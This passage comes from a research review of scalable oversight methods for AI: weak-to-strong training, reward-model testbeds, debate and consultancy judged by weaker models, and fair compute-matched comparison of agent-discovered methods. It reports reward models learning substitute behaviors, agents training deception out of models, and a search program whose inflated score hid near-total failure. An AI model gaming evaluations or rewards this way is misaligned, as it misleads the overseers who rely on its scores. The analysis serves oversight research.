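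One study used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student on 19 language datasets. For each dataset, it varied the share of overlap examples, which contain both easy and hard patterns, in the student's training data from 0 to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with this share. This is good evidence that the structure of the data matters, because the dataset and models stayed the same. In a simulation with artificial data, adding more examples with only easy or only hard patterns did not help the student outperform its teacher.

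It is less clear whether overlap explains differences between datasets. The share of overlap examples that the procedure detected ranged from 13% in PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, to 77% in Amazon reviews. It was 57–77% in the three sentiment datasets and 32–59% in the question-answering datasets, so task type is a rough guide to overlap. A sharper test would compare DREAM, which has questions about dialogues (59%), with Twitter sentiment (57%) and with PIQA, which has questions about everyday physics (32%). If overlap governs transfer, a method that exploits it should behave more similarly on DREAM and Twitter than on DREAM and PIQA, even though DREAM and PIQA are both question-answering datasets.

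Overlap might also depend on the models. Shin and colleagues found overlap examples with a small neural network and used them to train a model based on decision trees. The trend was similar, which suggests that overlap is partly a property of the data. They did not repeat this test with language models. If the examples that overlap differ between language models, a crossed design would show an interaction between dataset and model pair.

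### Whether a student knows what it knows

In their own method, Lang and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. If the classifier gives a probability above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

The classifier needs correct labels for training, so Lang and colleagues took them from another dataset, the science exam questions in ARC. Their method beat plain training in all six combinations of dataset and teacher, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. With the Qwen teacher, training the student on the ARC labels as a side task produced 75% of this gain on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Much of the gain therefore came from the extra correct labels.

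Lang and colleagues also tested the classifier on tasks it had not seen. The table gives the percent chance that it ranks a question the student gets right above one the student gets wrong. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92 | 89 |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 88 | 80 |
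| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 85 | 79 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous sentences) | 73 | 64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 69 | 48 |

The structural account predicts that the method would lose most of its advantage on GSM8K, because the classifier trained on ARC cannot identify the trustworthy answers there. Lang and colleagues did not run the full method on GSM8K, so this prediction is untested. The surface account also predicts trouble on mathematics, but does not explain why the classifier loses 21 points on GSM8K and only 3 on SciQ, when both datasets are new to it.

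Such a check takes few resources, but it requires correct labels for at least some questions in the new setting. Users who have no correct labels could still measure overlap.

### Testbeds built from many shifts

DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests image classifiers on new domains. In one of its datasets, a classifier trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then has to recognize the same objects in sketches. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method carefully, ordinary training did as well as algorithms designed for such shifts. A method can therefore seem to transfer better because the baseline was poorly tuned.

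Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built a similar testbed for oversight. It contains 69 shifts between reward models' training and test data, grouped into eight categories, and the 15 hardest form the benchmark. The goal is a reward model that still judges whether a reply follows instructions where human feedback is unreliable. By default, the reward models instead favored personas that resemble internet text. Methods that read a model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning but still often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behaviors.

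These failures fit the structural account. If two behaviors occur together in the training data, a reward model can learn to reward either one. The mistake shows only in settings where one behavior occurs without the other, so a new dataset in which they still occur together would not reveal it. Held-out settings for oversight methods should therefore include some in which the intended behavior and its likely substitutes do not occur together.

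### Debate and consultancy across task types

Some oversight methods help a judge without training any model. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask it questions.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two on nine tasks with four AI judges. On some tasks, the judge lacked information, because only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. On others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually less capable. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters, debate compared with the unaided judge as follows on text tasks:

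| Judge | Judge lacks the article | Judge has the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The judge's capability relative to the debaters and its access to information both matter, and they interact. Debate helps Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge when the debaters can quote an article it has not seen, but does harm when the judge is as capable as the debaters and has the same information. The missing article is a structural feature of the task, and Kenton and colleagues included the GPQA science questions both with and without an article to allow a direct comparison. Judges did better when they could read the article themselves than with any form of debate.

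The choice of baseline also affects the result. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but when the models could choose which answer to defend, consultancy led to higher accuracy than debate on the tasks with a hidden article.

More recent work suggests what a judge with full information needs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decide whether it was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy, measured by macro-F1 on a 100-point scale:

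| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Their lead over the judge when solving alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | +15.7 |

The first two rows have the same task and closely related models, yet debate helped in only one of them. The gap in solving ability does not explain the difference, because it was larger in the row without a gain. Elasky and colleagues attribute the gains to two conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the other two.

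This supports the structural account, but five pairings are weak evidence. A meaningless measure would have a 10% chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures, and Elasky and colleagues examined more than one measure. The gain in the first row also fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

Changing only the judge may reverse the effect of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be chance. Consultancy did not help the human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, people's accuracy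 also rose with debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%, but fell with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

### A crossed test of an alternative to debate

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, crossed three dimensions. In their method, two AI consultants who disagree look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds, after which a weaker judge decides. The table gives the method's lead over debate, in percentage points, on three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions:

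| Consultants | Judge | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | +3.6 | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | +15.9 | +12.7 | −6.8 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | GPT-4o-mini | +8.0 | +24.5 | +26.2 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Gemma-3-4B | +27.5 | +20.5 | +21.2 |

The consultants account for 58% of the variance in these twelve leads, the judge for 4% and the dataset for 1%. Interactions and noise make up the remaining 37%. Each lead comes from 72 to 153 questions, so chance could shift it by several points.

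All three datasets consist of expert-level multiple-choice questions, so the small share for the dataset does not mean that task type is unimportant. The share for the consultants is also hard to interpret, because Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which the two consultants initially disagreed, which gave each pair its own set of questions.

The consultants probably matter so much because they almost always ended up agreeing. When they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depended on whether that answer was right. Jiang and colleagues attribute the stronger pair's success to better calibration, meaning a closer match between stated confidence and accuracy. Their figures give only limited support for this, because GLM-4.6 nearly always reported high confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

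### Combinations that remain untested

None of the studies cited here crosses task type, model family and capability gap, either for oversight methods in general or for methods that an automatic search discovered. The closest ones leave out at least one of these dimensions or change two of them together:

| Study | What it crosses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Tasks and judges | One debater model in the main experiments |
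| Lang and colleagues | Datasets and teachers | One student, and the teacher's family changes along with the gap |
| Jiang and colleagues | Datasets, consultants and judges | One task type |
| Elasky and colleagues | Nothing fully | Different model families for code and logic |

Wen and colleagues tested two discovered methods on chat, mathematics and coding, but with only one model pair. The smallest experiment that crosses task type, model family and gap would use two of each, or eight settings per method. Two of each would be too few to estimate how much leads vary across all tasks or families, but enough to detect a large interaction like the one between BoolQ and the GPT-2 teacher.

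## Comparing methods at equal compute

A method can beat its baseline because it is a better idea or because it had more computing and tuning behind it. A compute-matched comparison rules out the second explanation by giving both the same resources. A discovered method and its baseline can differ in four budgets:

| Budget | What it covers | What matching it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute per run | Everything that goes into one finished student, including all random seeds | Whether the method makes better use of a training budget |
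| Compute at use | Running the student on each new question | Whether the method is better for someone who pays per answer |
| Tuning trials | The hyperparameter values tried in each new setting | Whether the method is better or only better adjusted |
| Search cost | The agents, researchers and training runs behind the method | Whether this was a good way to look for a method |

A developer who adopts a published method can ignore the compute used to find it, because someone else has already run the search, but a laboratory considering another search has to count that compute. The compute needed to run the method matters a lot for a reward model that scores millions of replies, but very little for a student model that labels one dataset.

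### A method that averages 16 students

CCS with evolution strategy, the method from Wen and colleagues' search that reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat data, trains each student in three steps:

1. It looks for a pattern in the student's activations that separates better replies from worse ones, and compares the resulting verdicts with the teacher's labels.
2. It fine-tunes the student once on a resampled dataset, in which examples appear more often if the pattern and the teacher agree on them.
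3. It adjusts the student by trial and error. It makes a small random change to the student's parameters, then the opposite change, and tests both on 200 unlabeled examples. The student moves towards whichever change makes its verdicts more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.

The method repeats all this with 16 random seeds. To answer a test question, all 16 students judge the two replies in both orders, and the method averages their verdicts after dropping the most extreme 15% at each end. That takes 32 model runs per question, compared with one run for a single student that sees each question once.

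The third step also adds to the training compute. Each adjustment takes 800 runs of the model (200 examples, two orders, two changes). Training on an example takes roughly two to three times as much compute as running the model on it, so one ordinary pass through 10,000 training examples in both orders would take about as much compute as 50 to 75 adjustments. If the method made 300 adjustments per student, all 16 students together would take as much compute as 80 to 110 ordinary passes.

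The best of the four earlier methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand reached 0.23. Their description does not mention averaging several students for these baselines or giving them equal compute. Their chart of the baselines shows standard errors, so they probably ran each one several times. But the average score of several students is not the same as the score of their averaged verdicts, which is usually higher. Two of the four results needed for a fair comparison are therefore missing:

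| | One student | 16 students, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.23 | Unknown |
| CCS with evolution strategy | Unknown | 0.93 |

The upper right cell would show how much averaging alone can improve the baseline, and the lower left would show how well the new method does without averaging.

A stricter comparison would give the baseline the same total compute, which is 80 to 110 passes in this example. Using it all to train one student would work poorly, because students that train too long learn their teacher's errors. Researchers should be free to use the compute for more students, more teachers or several rounds of relabeling, as long as they don't use the hidden labels to choose among these options.

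Averaging probably explains only part of the lead. It removes random differences between students, but not the mistakes they all learned from the same teacher. Other methods from the search also did well with a single student. For example, MDL curriculum makes the equivalent of four passes through the data and ends with one student. It reached 0.68, though that score still includes a selection effect.

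The ceiling should get the same treatment as the baseline. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.93 then corresponds to a score of 78.6%. If averaging 16 students trained on correct labels raised the ceiling to 82%, the same score would give a PGR of only 0.85.

### What an ensemble can add

An ensemble is a group of models that vote. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, used ensembles of teachers and left the student's training method unchanged. They train up to five small models one after another on the same correct labels. Each new model concentrates on the tokens (pieces of words) that the earlier ones got wrong. Its vote has the weight

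weight = log[(1 − ε) / ε] + log[ε₀ / (1 − ε₀)]

where ε is its error rate on the reweighted tokens and ε₀ is the error rate of the original pretrained model. A model that is no better than the pretrained one gets no vote.

The table shows accuracies in percent for teachers with 3 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. Both PGRs use the single teacher's score as the zero point.

| Dataset | One teacher | Ensemble | Student of one teacher | Student of the ensemble | Ceiling | PGR, one teacher | PGR, ensemble |
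|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.02 | 57.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Quartz | 81.25 | 85.20 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Math-mc | 61.74 | 64.00 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

Better teachers alone raised PGR by about 0.4 to 0.5. A search that compared a method using five teachers with a baseline using one could mistake this gain for a better way of training students. Accuracy rose by only two to three points, but the gain looks large in PGR because the gaps it divides by are small. If the ensemble's own score is used as the zero point instead, the PGRs are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.53.

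Adding teachers increases training time and the compute needed for labeling, but the finished student takes no more compute to run. A developer runs the teacher ensemble only during training, whereas averaging 16 students requires running all of them on every question.

Weighting the models equally did not work nearly as well. In twelve comparisons by Agrawal and colleagues, five equally weighted teachers beat a single teacher six times, by less than a point each time, and lost six times, by up to 5.4 points. The later models may be weak on their own because they concentrate on difficult tokens.

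In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the teachers differed only in their random seeds. On three image datasets with shifted data, averaging three teachers raised the student's mean accuracy from 46.8% to 49.7%, while Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, reached 51.5% with three teachers. On these image datasets, averaging accounts for about 60% of RAVEN's gain over plain training, but it did not help on Amazon reviews.

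Matching budgets can also increase a method's lead. Co-supervised learning used five or seven teachers, so Jeon and colleagues also tested RAVEN with the same number. RAVEN's lead over co-supervised learning grew from 2.0 points to 3.7.

### Tuning in held-out settings

A comparison at equal compute can still favor the method that researchers tuned more carefully. If they try ten learning rates for one method in a held-out setting and report the highest PGR, this selection inflates that method's result but not the result of a baseline they ran only once.

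There are three reasonable rules for tuning:

| Rule | How researchers choose the values | What the result shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen values | They keep the values from the search | How the method works without adjustment | A good idea may fail because of an unsuitable learning rate |
| Weak labels only | They use the teacher's labels or other information that a user would have | What a user without correct labels can expect | Agreement with the teacher rewards copying its mistakes |
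| Equal trials | They give each method the same number of tries and use the hidden labels to pick the best | How well each method can do with ideal tuning | The scores are too high for real use |

The choice of rule can matter a lot. In early stopping, for example, Burns and colleagues lost two-thirds of the possible gain by relying on weak labels.

Giving two methods the same number of trials doesn't always bias their scores equally. If one method's results vary by 0.10 PGR between trials and another's by 0.05, picking the best of ten adds 0.15 to the first method's score and 0.08 to the second's. Researchers can correct for this by rerunning each chosen configuration with new seeds and new questions.

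Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is still useful for diagnosis. If a method does well with ideal tuning but badly with frozen settings, its idea transfers but it needs new settings. Researchers could then look for a rule that chooses those settings without correct labels.

A report should give the number of settings tried as well as the tuning rule. Wen and colleagues retuned two methods for mathematics and coding, but don't say how many values they tried or which score they used to choose among those values. Jeon and colleagues chose the learning rate and training length for each experiment by a grid search on validation loss. RAVEN also had a warm-up phase with three possible lengths, so its grid could contain up to three times as many combinations as the grid for plain training.

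### Agents against one-shot human ideas

Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained faults such as deception out of small models, gave every method one H200 GPU (a data-center chip) for about 30 minutes. Each method had to return a single trained model, so none could gain by averaging many models during inference. These rules made training and inference compute roughly equal across methods. The time limit favors methods that learn quickly, and a different method might win after 30 hours. Testing the leading methods at several training lengths would show whether their ranking changes.

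The study also compared the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety, wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals, trained each with three seeds and scored them with the same evaluator. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The two sides had very different budgets for search and tuning. These are rough figures per fault, calculated from the study's averages and maximum times:

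| | Agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods scored | 150 | 4 |
| GPU hours for training | 75 | 6 |
| Feedback | A score after every method | None |
| Cost of the agents' or researchers' time | Up to $960 | Up to $5,100 |

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, the agents' result is the best of many noisy scores, and researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. They take it as evidence for a division of labor in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

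The difference in selection could shift the comparison by several points. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 150 equally good methods will score about 8 points too high on average, while the best of four, each averaged over three seeds, will score only about 2 points too high.

Feedback probably mattered more, because an agent can see that one unimproved benchmark has reduced its score to zero and repair the method, but a researcher with one attempt cannot. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

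Humans and agents sometimes had much the same idea. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both train the model to give its own honest answers under pressure. The human proposal described its training settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no scores to use for tuning. The agents developed their version, which closed 82% of the gap, through a long series of scored attempts.

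Another experiment in the study did match the budgets. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas added little as starting points for agents that had all read a literature survey. It is still unknown what the researchers would have achieved with 150 scored attempts of their own.

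Wen and colleagues' search may have cost about as much as the human work it outperformed. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, that comes to $16,800 before computing costs, compared with about $18,000 for the agents. But the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' code.

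### Curves of score against budget

A final score doesn't show how much effort went into getting it. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) recommends reporting a curve of the best model's expected score after one try, two tries and so on. The paper also uses such curves to estimate the budgets behind published results. In one case the baselines had received too little tuning, and in another the researchers had used about 18 GPU days without reporting it.

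Researchers can calculate the whole curve from one set of runs. Suppose five runs with random hyperparameters have PGRs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. There are ten ways to pick two of them, and the better of the two averages 0.40. For N runs in ascending order of score, the general formula is

expected best of n = sum over i of [score of run i × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dodge and colleagues' original formula gives 0.38 in this example, because it allows the same run to count twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the original estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one.

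Such a curve would make the comparison fairer by letting readers compare the roughly four human ideas with the agents' first four methods. If a team of agents scored its 150 methods at a steady rate over 48 hours, it tried about 20 in the 6.4 hours it needed to overtake the researchers. By this estimate, the researchers did better per attempt, and the agents overtook them by making many more attempts.

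The formula assumes independent tries, but an agent's later methods build on its earlier ones, so each try should be a whole search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three systems for evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. They ran each system 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On a task about planning data transfers, EvoX ranked last of the three when each system ran one search, but first when each kept the best result from 40.

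The best way to divide a budget also differed between systems. With about 800 programs to try on a scheduling task, EvoX did best with four searches of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 searches of 22 steps. A comparison at one fixed setting could therefore favor either system.

For oversight methods, the curve should also show the held-out score of whichever method leads after each try. The leader's search score cannot fall as the search continues, even if each new leader is merely luckier than the last. A stall or drop in the held-out score shows when further search stopped being useful. Researchers should calculate held-out scores only after the search has ended.

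### Random search as a control

The best score in a search rises as more methods are tried, even at random, so a rising curve doesn't prove that the search learns from its results. Li and Talwalkar argued in 2019 for using random search as a control in the automated design of neural networks. In a search for oversight methods, the control would be a set of methods that agents write independently, without seeing any scores. The control should have the same compute budget as the real search, and researchers would keep the best method from each.

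Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested evolutionary search against this kind of sampling. One step of evolution used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs. An independent program used only 4,000 to 6,000. At equal numbers of programs, evolution therefore had roughly six times the budget. The table shows by how much its best score exceeded that of sampling, as a range across the three systems:

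| Task | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points in a triangle) | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2–6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| Scheduling language model requests | 0% | 0% |

Matching tokens reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%, so evolution had little advantage on most tasks to begin with. Checking the programs had a much larger effect on one task, transaction scheduling. One system had appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five on this task, but its best program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Removing such programs cut its lead to 2%.

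These results come from GPT-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead over sampling on the three practical tasks was 30% at equal tokens, and on data transfers it was 53–59%. The GPT-5-mini comparison also ended at a budget where sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks but evolution had not. The value of feedback depends on the task, the model and the budget, so a search for oversight methods needs its own sampling control.

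Such a control would be simpler to match in one respect, because every oversight method needs a training run, whether or not an agent wrote it with feedback. Independent proposals would save tokens but not GPU time, so equal numbers of training runs would mean close to equal compute.

The available evidence suggests that feedback helps agents find oversight methods. In early trials by Wen and colleagues, the search made much less progress when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas sounded convincing but did not work, and too many were variations on the same approach. Wen and colleagues did not repeat this test at full scale. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents share results, the proportion of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from one run, and the agents could still see their own scores.

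Agents can also learn from experiments that never reach the official evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes agents that test and adjust their programs between formal evaluations. These agents matched the final quality of rival systems with a fraction of the formal evaluations, but whether they also cost less depended on the model and budget. Wen and colleagues' agents also ran their own experiments between submissions, so a random-search control for them should match their total GPU time and tokens rather than their number of submissions.
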